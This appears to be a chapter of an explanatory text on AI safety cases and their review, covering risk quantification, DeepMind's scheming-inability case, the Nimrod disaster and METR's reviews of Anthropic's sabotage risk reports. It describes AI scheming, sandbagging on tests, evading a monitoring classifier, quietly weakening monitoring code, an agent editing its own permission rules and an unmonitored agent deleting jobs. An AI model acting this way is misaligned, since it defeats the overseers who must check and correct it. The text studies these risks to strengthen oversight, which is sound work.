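Aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence from tests alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing by itself cannot support such claims.

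To show that the coding agent causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a billion tasks, the company would have to test it on three billion tasks, which is 1,500 years of work at the present rate. It could run thousands of tests at once, because software is easier to copy than aircraft, but it would still have to invent three billion realistic tasks, recognise every failure, and leave the model unchanged until the test was over. If the staged tasks omitted a situation that arises once in 100 million real ones, the test could not establish the claimed rate, however many tasks the company ran.

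Aircraft manufacturers rely on understanding how their software works. They specify what it must do, then review, analyse and test the code against the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody yet understands a large AI model in such detail, and they judge that testing it from the outside gives very low confidence. They suggest a simpler component, called a guard, that checks the AI's actions and that engineers can understand thoroughly. The coding agent's permission check is such a guard. A stricter version could refuse every permanent deletion and let the agent only mark data to be removed 30 days later. The company could then support much of its claim by analysing a short program.

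### Estimates from experts

When there is too little data, risk analysts ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, the experts revise their own, and the analysts combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies between those two limits.

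This procedure reduces overconfidence and makes the reasoning visible, but it cannot supply knowledge the experts lack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to common ones. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

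SaferAI therefore also tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two groups of human experts. It also rated AI models with top scores on one hacking test as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did, because that test consists only of competition puzzles. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, identifies a problem of circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. If models in general underestimate some danger, the simulated experts may all do so too.

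### Scenario models

A scenario model divides a route to harm into steps that experts can estimate separately. In SaferAI's method, analysts calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that every step succeeds, and the resulting harm. They first estimate the risk without AI, then estimate how a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty would change each number.

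In a simplified example with invented figures, thirty criminal groups each attack ten companies a year. An attack requires three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, so 2% of the 300 attacks succeed. At £2 million each, these six attacks cost £12 million a year. If an AI model raises the probabilities to 60%, 50% and 20%, then 6% of attacks succeed and the cost rises to £36 million. Most of the increase comes from the last step, so the developer learns which ability to test and where a safeguard would help most.

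In practice, analysts use ranges instead of single numbers. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results form a distribution, which analysts can use to estimate, for example, the probability that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to a set of cyberattack scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale.

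Murray and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Their risk model does not include the likely link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. It probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. It covers selected scenarios in detail but does not estimate the total risk. They also note that if testers failed to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or the model hid them, the risk estimates for every scenario would be too low.

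Jackson and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind SaferAI's method, raise further objections. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified", since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling these dependencies is laborious, because ten parameters form 45 pairs. Incomplete coverage also makes many of the results lower bounds on risk, which can help compare safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe. Finally, nobody can check predictions about catastrophes that have not happened against real outcomes.

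Their main remedy is to build several models with different assumptions. If all of them rank the same safeguard as the most useful, a developer can act on that even when their estimates of total damage differ widely. Agreement on the total is weaker evidence, because the models may share an error. In a safety case, scenario models are therefore best for finding weak points and for showing that a risk is too high. They are less suited to showing that a risk is low, because a low result shows only that the scenarios someone chose to model seem unlikely.

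### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief and update it as evidence comes in. They let a developer combine expert judgement with a small number of tests, but the result can depend heavily on the starting belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, the expert needs to specify only part of that belief, and the analyst then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that part.

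Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident, before any joint test, that the coding agent's safeguards miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000. The claim to support is that they miss at most 1 in 500. The most pessimistic assumption is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is barely above 1 in 500, because tests have the most trouble telling these two apart. After *n* attempts without a failure, the reviewer's confidence in the claim is at least:

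**0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.998ⁿ)**

A reviewer who starts at 90% reaches 95% after about 750 attempts, half the number that the test would otherwise need. A reviewer who starts at 50% needs about 2,940. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90%, so the record has to include evidence for that figure other than the test. For a conventional program, this evidence might be a careful analysis of its code and the good track record of similar programs. Evidence this strong is seldom available for a new AI model.

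A related approach, bootstrapping, builds confidence in stages. Successful testing justifies limited use, and limited use without failures justifies wider use. For the coding agent, the first stage would be the trial on the company's own projects. But each new model version makes the earlier record weaker evidence, and a rare shared cause of failure may not appear until use is widespread. Early users also bear the risk while the developer collects evidence.

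### Combining different kinds of evidence

Since every method has gaps, safety engineers combine several. For the coding agent, they might use the joint test, an analysis of the permission check's code, near-miss counts and practice restores from backups. A fault that one method misses may show up in another.

How much an additional piece of evidence raises confidence depends on how independent it is of the rest. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a test result is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The result raises the reviewer's confidence to 83%. A second result of the same strength raises it to 96% if the two are independent, but leaves it at 83% if the second repeats the first. Two tests are less independent if they use the same staged commands or both assume that the database labels are correct. The company should therefore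 record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and note where they overlap.

For some dangers, even this will not produce a number that anyone should trust, and developers use verbal ratings such as "very low" instead.

### The acceptance record

Someone has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after all the calculations. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, safety cases for systems this critical normally include a quantitative summary showing that each hazard is below its target. The reviewers found no such summary in Google DeepMind's case. DeepMind had listed several possible defeaters and expected its conclusion to hold anyway, but it did not quantify the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable.

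No safety case can remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* requires someone to assess the risk an accepted defeater poses, communicate that risk and agree to bear it, so recording the defeater is not enough.

The coding agent's company still has one serious doubt, about kinds of attempt that do not appear in its logs. These could cause up to about 1.5 losses a year, so noting them is not enough. The company decides to let the agent work only for customers with backups that the agent cannot reach. Twenty-nine practice restorations all succeed, which shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of restorations fail. The invented record might then read as follows.

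| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | H1, destruction of production data, at 2,000,000 tasks a year |
| Target | 0.4 losses a year |
| Main evidence | 1,500 staged attempts through the complete system, 20 to 31 July 2026; none got past all three safeguards |
| Result | At most 0.4 losses a year from the kinds of attempt tested, with 95% confidence |
| Figure not relied on | 0.2 losses a year, from multiplying the separate miss rates |
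| Assumptions | 200 attempts a year; staged attempts resemble real ones; safeguards cover every task; no unguarded route to production data |
| Doubt refuted | Engineers may have fitted the permission check's rules to old commands: all 1,500 commands were new |
| Doubt accepted | Kinds of attempt absent from the logs may get through, up to about 1.5 times a year |
| Reason for accepting it | Backups should restore at least 90% of cases, which leaves about 0.2 permanent losses a year from both sources |
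| Condition | No access to production data for customers without such backups |
| People and date | Head of testing recommended, head of safety accepted (both named), 7 August 2026 |
| Communicated to | Every customer that gives the agent access to production data |
| End | 15 September 2026, when the search for unguarded routes goes out of date; earlier after any loss or change of version |

The figure of 0.2 permanent losses comes from adding 0.4 and 1.5 and taking a tenth. Like the earlier product of upper bounds, it is cautious and not an exact 95% bound. A reviewer could challenge it by asking whether the practice restorations resembled a real emergency, or whether the mistake that deletes the data could also damage the backup.

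The entry on communication matters because the company earns the profits, but its customers could lose their data. The head of safety can accept the risk for the company, but a customer such as a hospital may tolerate less risk than an online shop, and it can refuse access only if it knows the residual risk.

The company should also decide beforehand how many losses would contradict the recorded estimate. If attempts get past all three safeguards 0.4 times a year on average, the chance of at least one such loss in the first year is 33%, so a single loss would not prove the estimate wrong. The chance of two or more is about 6%, and of three or more less than 1%. The company investigates any loss. After a second one within a year, it should withdraw the agent's access to production data until it has a new estimate.

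## How an external reviewer tests a safety case

The head of safety for the coding agent has accepted the remaining risk, and an external reviewer must now judge whether that decision was justified. The reviewer should start by assuming the system is not safe to use and try to refute the safety case, because the people who wrote it have already spent months looking for reasons to believe it.

The reviewer first establishes what the case covers and which decision it supports, then makes an independent list of hazards. The reviewer next examines the evidence and the tests behind it, then considers doubts and counter-arguments, and finally reports what they did and did not check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* publicly documents most of this procedure on a real case.

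### The DeepMind case and its reviewers

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a paper about tests of stealth and situational awareness. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to show that the model's goals were good. It argued that the model could not do severe harm even if they were bad, in two steps:

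1. To cause severe harm, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, because it did badly on tasks that stand in for them.

If both steps hold, the conclusion follows.

Six people reviewed the case, each for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked from public documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had much less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. They used Assurance 2.0, the strict form of claims, arguments and evidence, and one of its inventors, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the review.

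Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. Those notes contained many of the concerns the team later developed. The reviewers credit their structured method with bringing out the problems, but they had studied it only a week before this first reading, and nobody read the case without it for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the method added to ordinary expertise.

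### The decision and the scope

A reviewer needs to know which decision a safety case supports, because a document can be good research and still be poor grounds for releasing a model. DeepMind cited the safety case in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, its published summary of the model. But in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy published later, it described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model, so they judged the case as if DeepMind had.

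The scope was also unclear. In DeepMind's diagram, the main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text covered only harm from scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". If the model caused severe harm by mistake rather than by scheming, that would disprove the claim in the diagram but not the argument in the text.

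The paper also did not define severe harm. In separate work, DeepMind had written that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that, until society does, the developer has to state what its case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for four months and to cover the model's immediate successors. The reviewers objected that no measurement would show when it had stopped holding. The case also relied on the model lacking abilities such as planning and awareness of context, but these make a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to create them.

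A reviewer should check whether the safety case file is complete. DeepMind's paper came without a model of the system, risk targets or a residual-risk assessment. With closer contact with DeepMind, the review team could have returned the case and asked for the missing documents. Instead, it spent much of its time writing substitutes for them.

### An independent list of hazards

The team worked out its own routes to severe harm and developed four in detail. Two were indirect, because today's model would weaken the defences that have to contain a more capable one later. For example, a model helping to write monitoring software might add a rule to skip certain files, in a change small enough to pass code review. The defences could also weaken without any bad intent, if staff handed the model so much work that nobody understood the monitoring any more.

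In the other two routes, the model caused the harm itself, either deliberately or because an employee had given it too much access. The reviewers judged that an employee's mistake could lead to severe harm even if the model had neither stealth nor situational awareness. If they are right, the first step of DeepMind's argument does not support the broad claim in its diagram.

A reviewer of the coding agent could do the same exercise in an afternoon. The company tries new versions of the agent on its own projects, which presumably include the permission check, so the agent might edit the rules meant to restrain it. The hazard log does not list this as a possible cause of lost production data. The company would then have to either add it to the log or prove that the agent cannot change those rules, even though the reviewer has not shown that this happens.

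### Tracing claims down and evidence up

No reviewer can trace every claim to its source, so reviewers pick the claims on which the conclusion depends most. One such claim in DeepMind's case was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past.

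DeepMind also claimed that experts agree severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and cited two works. The reviewers found that one supports the need for some awareness in deliberate scheming but does not specify how much. The other also discusses failures that need no awareness. A reviewer who checked only that the claim had citations would have accepted it.

With the coding agent's full records, the reviewer can trace claims to the raw data. The claim that at most 1 attempt in 500 gets through depends on 1,500 staged attempts, none of which succeeded. If 2% of the recorded results were wrong, a random sample of 150 transcripts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But a single success would have failed the test, and if one transcript had a success wrongly recorded as a failure, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it. The reviewer should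 therefore compare all 1,500 results with the test database's own record of deletions, which a short program can do.

In tracing upward, the reviewer starts from a piece of evidence and identifies the claims it affects. This can expose evidence that the company left out of its argument. Suppose the reviewer picks exception E-07 from the company's files, which records that the permission check was off for one customer in July. The company accepted the risk in August on the assumption that the safeguards cover every task. The reviewer asks for the test that proved the check had restarted. If the company cannot produce it, that assumption has no support, and a reviewer who read only the documents cited in the safety case would have missed the problem.

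### Repeating and weighing the tests

A reviewer can repeat a test with the developer's material or with new material. Rerunning the company's 1,500 commands would check its record-keeping, but the more serious doubt is whether its list was too narrow, which the reviewer could check by writing 300 new commands. If none of the 300 got through, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1%, too high to confirm a limit of 1 in 500. But if a kind of attempt that the company had missed succeeded repeatedly, the company's estimate would no longer hold.

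DeepMind released its tests as open source, so outsiders could rerun them. The reviewers did not rerun them, but assessed how much the published results could prove. Their most useful finding was that the tests overlapped. Of the 11 tests of situational awareness, 9 checked whether the model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

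If a model with situational awareness still fails any one test half the time, it would fail all 3 of 3 independent tests once in 8 tries, but all 11 of 11 only once in 2,048.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get past a classifier that was monitoring it. In a third test, models steered people into bad decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. This is poor evidence that the models are incapable of stealth, although they may have succeeded more through persuasion than stealth.

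For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the measured behaviour in these tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real use, where it might have tools, memory and information from earlier sessions. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable as a discipline, but the ratings were of little direct use to the team.

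### Listing defeaters

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element of it, and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised in its own paper. They labelled each defeater to link it to the claim it challenged, and suggested ways to resolve many of them. The table lists five.

| Claim | Defeater | Raised by | Suggested answer |
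|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both abilities | The prompt may supply the information that an unaware model lacks | Reviewers | Show that the model lacks both abilities |
| Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | Reviewers tire, and one cause may defeat several layers of oversight | Reviewers | Measure how oversight performs under realistic attack |
| Oversight of AI will be as strong as oversight of people | Commercial pressure may weaken it | DeepMind | Limit the claim to a setting with named oversight measures |
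| The stealth tests reflect real scheming | They mostly test the model without its tools and surrounding software | Reviewers | Test the complete system, or narrow the claim |
| The stealth tests may not carry over to sabotage of code or research | The tasks may be too hard or too specific | DeepMind | Add tests, or argue why these ones generalise |

The first row changes what DeepMind would have to prove. If harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. But if one ability is enough, because the prompt or a careless employee makes up for the other, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

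The reviewers looked for historical counterexamples to the claim about oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update went through a privileged channel and involved no stealth. Their other main example, the trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because the loss was less than half of what they count as severe.

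The claim as written covers anything people do under ordinary oversight, so it applies to both incidents even if DeepMind answers that they were accidents and that its case is about sabotage. A saboteur could also submit the same kind of faulty update on purpose and let everyone assume it was a mistake.

### Building a counter-case

The team built three counter-cases. A counter-case combines several defeaters, each of which challenges one point in a safety case, into an argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The argument has its own evidence, and it does not have to show that harm will happen.

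The first concerned DeepMind's tests. DeepMind acknowledged that a model may fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers noted that a model aware enough to recognise a test of awareness could choose to fail it, so failure alone cannot establish that the model is unaware. They also complained that DeepMind offered no proof that sandbagging had not occurred, but this demand is too strict because nobody could prove that from test scores. Their related complaint, that DeepMind used no technique to reduce the risk, such as examining the model's internal states, is fairer.

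The second counter-case, about human oversight, is the most damaging. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of a model may share one flaw. Overseers get tired and come to trust the system. DeepMind had conceded several of these points in its own list of defeaters, yet it still assumed in the first step of its argument that oversight of AI would be at least as good as oversight of employees.

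In the third, the reviewers argued that tests of a product can never be enough without evidence about the organisation. The developer may update the model after the test, the test software may have faults, and commercial pressure may override a safety concern. These points are true, and they are a reason not to release a model on the strength of this document alone, but they would apply equally to a much better set of tests.

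### Whether the standard was fair to DeepMind

DeepMind made the review possible by publishing its safety case. The reviewers praised its clear structure, thoughtful tests and frank list of defeaters, and found its reasoning more explicit than that in most public justifications for releasing a model. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

If the case was exploratory research, some of the criticism does not apply, because a paper that proposes a new kind of safety argument does not need to include a residual-risk assessment for the whole of Google. DeepMind may also have such documents internally, since the reviewers could establish only that it had not published them. But a company that cites a safety case in a model card invites people to rely on it.

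Whatever the purpose was, the main claim is broader than the argument for it, the awareness tests overlap heavily, and the premise about human oversight lacks evidence. None of these findings shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Reporting what the reviewer checked

Readers tend to assume a favourable review covers everything, so the report has to state the review's limits. A reviewer of the coding agent might include a summary like this invented example.

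| Part of the case | What the reviewer did | What the reviewer did not check |
|---|---|---|
| C2: 200 attempts a year | Recounted the 410 attempts in 25 months of logs | Whether the logs missed any attempts |
| C3: at most 1 in 500 gets through | Compared 1,500 results with the database's deletion record; ran 300 new commands | Kinds of attempt that neither side thought of |
| C4: no unguarded route to production data | Interviewed the searchers and repeated part of their search of 15 June | Passwords created since that date |
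| Backups restore at least 90% of cases | Watched 2 practice restorations | The other 27, beyond reading their records |

The reviewer should also report which requests the company refused. A refusal may have a good reason, such as protecting a customer's privacy, but readers need to know which part of the conclusion it affects.

### AI Assurance Levels

A reviewer with more access and more time can reach a firmer conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. In the table, black-box access means auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access includes some of its internals, and white-box access includes all of them. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

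| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a permissible conclusion | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions, with filters on and off; some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that departs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
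| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; full safety cases, decision records, sample logs, staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Faults outside the samples; hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
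| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, several independent teams, unannounced visits | The company obeyed agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lowest levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss fraud. An AAL-1 auditor trusts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

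Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment started soon.

The higher levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws correct conclusions about what they examined but wrong ones about the company. One cause is choosing to examine the most visible system. An auditor who tested Anthropic's public products in early 2026 could have correctly reported that the classifiers against biological misuse were running, but would have missed the gap on the contractor platforms.

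By these definitions, the DeepMind review falls short of AAL-1, because the team had no special access to the model and almost no internal information. With four person-months of work, the team could conclude that the published argument did not justify the claim. Even a flawless argument would not have let them conclude that the claim was true, because nobody had checked that the tests took place as described.

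### An independent check that failed

Access to a safety case helps only if the reviewer reads it. On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot duct. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the fleet, completed the year before, should have identified this danger. The ministry asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

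BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a project team at the ministry carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, was both open and unclassified. The project team later rated it "Tolerable" without adequate grounds.

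QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports. It had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and never clarified its own role. The project team did not properly appoint the Independent Safety Advisor who should have audited the case. The file recorded an independent approval, although nobody independent had examined the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

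A reviewer could have exposed the problem by sorting the hazard log by status, which takes minutes, and then asking for the evidence behind each improved rating, starting with the hazards that could kill people. The change in H73 from "Open" to "Tolerable" would have led the reviewer directly to the duct.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer should quantify such an assumption. Thirty years without a fire of this kind is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every ten years across the fleet. But BAE Systems' predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so by 2004 the relevant record was only about 15 years long, which is compatible with one fire every five years. In November 2004 a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up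 call.

### What a reviewer should do differently

Reviewers should talk to the people who use the system. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that staff at the Nimrods' home base had no part in the safety case and that very few knew it existed. For the coding agent, that means the engineers who approve commands, who know best how often they click "approve" without reading.

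*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) also found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. The people preparing the cases set out to argue that equipment was safe when they should have looked for what could make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave therefore proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" and bringing their preparation back in-house. In a statement that December, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

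A reviewer should be especially suspicious of diagrams. Haddon-Cave had seen charts in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort. The notation used in the DeepMind review could also give false comfort, although the review reduces this danger by marking the open defeaters on the diagram.

His advice to keep safety cases succinct, with few documents, seems to conflict with their request to DeepMind for many more. A short argument can satisfy both if each claim in it cites a detailed record elsewhere. A reviewer who receives 2,000 pages should first ask for the ten-page argument and record any difficulty in producing it as a finding.

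There is disagreement about whether a safety case should name individuals. The DeepMind reviewers want the organisation to be the author, because employees find it hard to hear their own work attacked. But Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that responsibility in the Nimrod affair had become so diluted that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. The coding agent's records suggest a compromise, in which the company is the author and a named person accepts the risk.

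In the same speech, he urged people to keep asking "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. A reviewer can avoid the same position by agreeing their role in writing at the start and refusing to sign for any report they have not read.

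## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had only public documents, but METR has had much better access to Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five rounds of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the longest public series of its kind. It saw far more of the company in the last round than in the first, but its readers could check less of what it found.

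### How Anthropic reaches "very low" and "low"

Anthropic's sabotage reports assess the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic lists ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. For each one, it names the factors that lower the risk and estimates their strength. It then gives general reasons to think all of them less likely, and states the result in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use in summer 2025 as very low, "but not fully negligible".

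A rating in words can cover a wide range of probabilities. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could endorse the rating.

The general claims changed as the models improved. In 2025, Anthropic relied partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it had dropped that claim. It argued instead that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model could not hide such goals, and that the model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out long plans.

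In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new report covered models up to 15 July, including an internal one that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the higher rating seems to reflect lower confidence more than a measured rise in danger. The report also covered the unmonitored agent that deleted jobs and the misconfigured training-data filters. Both weaken the earlier argument for "very low", which depended on sound training and on monitors that would catch a misbehaving model.

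Anthropic separately rates the risk from automated research, meaning AI that does research and development with little human help. It rated this risk "low" in August. The blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating as unchanged but Anthropic as less confident in it, because the models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. But METR's review of the previous report gives the February rating as "very low".

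### The five rounds compared

| Review | Subject | Material METR saw | Time | Anthropic's redactions and veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one employee interview | 20 August to 28 October | Small cuts to its own report; checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Report dated 11 February, review in March | Five passages cut from its own report |
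| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | The report and some non-public material | Report in February, review in May | No redactions for METR to assess |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report, nothing else | Report in August, "relatively lightweight" review on 20 October | Could veto or redact METR's review; did neither |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report, and the pace of research | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

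### October 2025: an answer that changed

Near the start of the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad intentions in its reasoning. Such penalties could have taught the model to hide those intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic at first called the training pressure on the model's reasoning negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public report could not have found this error, because the evidence was inside the company.

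METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat, but METR managed to interview only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence for a long list of assumptions. METR expected its methods at the time to fail if a developer tried to game the review.

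Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for its redactions: that the text would help people misuse AI, or that it was commercially sensitive to a degree the public benefit did not justify. METR judged the cuts by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's
- whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

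METR found the balance reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the differences between models, including the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. Anthropic agreed to state publicly that it had shared an estimate of this increase with METR. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so anyone relying on METR's assessment on this point was also relying on Anthropic.

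METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final 12 were new, so METR had dropped at least 11 of the original 23 by publication, many because Anthropic had improved its report.

### March 2026: agreement despite weaker reasoning

In March, METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage, this time by Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible". However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds significant issues with the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims it grades, compared with 3 of 16 in the pilot review. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the pilot review graded a report that Anthropic had already revised, while the March review graded an original. METR did not consider any of the issues serious enough to overturn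 the conclusion.

METR had two main objections. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed this possibility in depth. Anthropic also had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not think would reliably detect new abilities. METR recorded its own view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals.

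METR was more confident in the overall rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable to consider this evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model, and a reviewer who has to report before release will not have it either.

Private correspondence with Anthropic eased some of METR's concerns and increased others. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It also described a human check of those environments, which removed much of METR's concern. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly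 less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

The redactions did little harm in this round. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but that publishing all five would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

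Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed the original and revised versions in separate documents, explained the differences, and recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first thought good enough to publish. If METR had released only the second review, there would be no record of the problems Anthropic fixed.

### May 2026: a rating without adequate support

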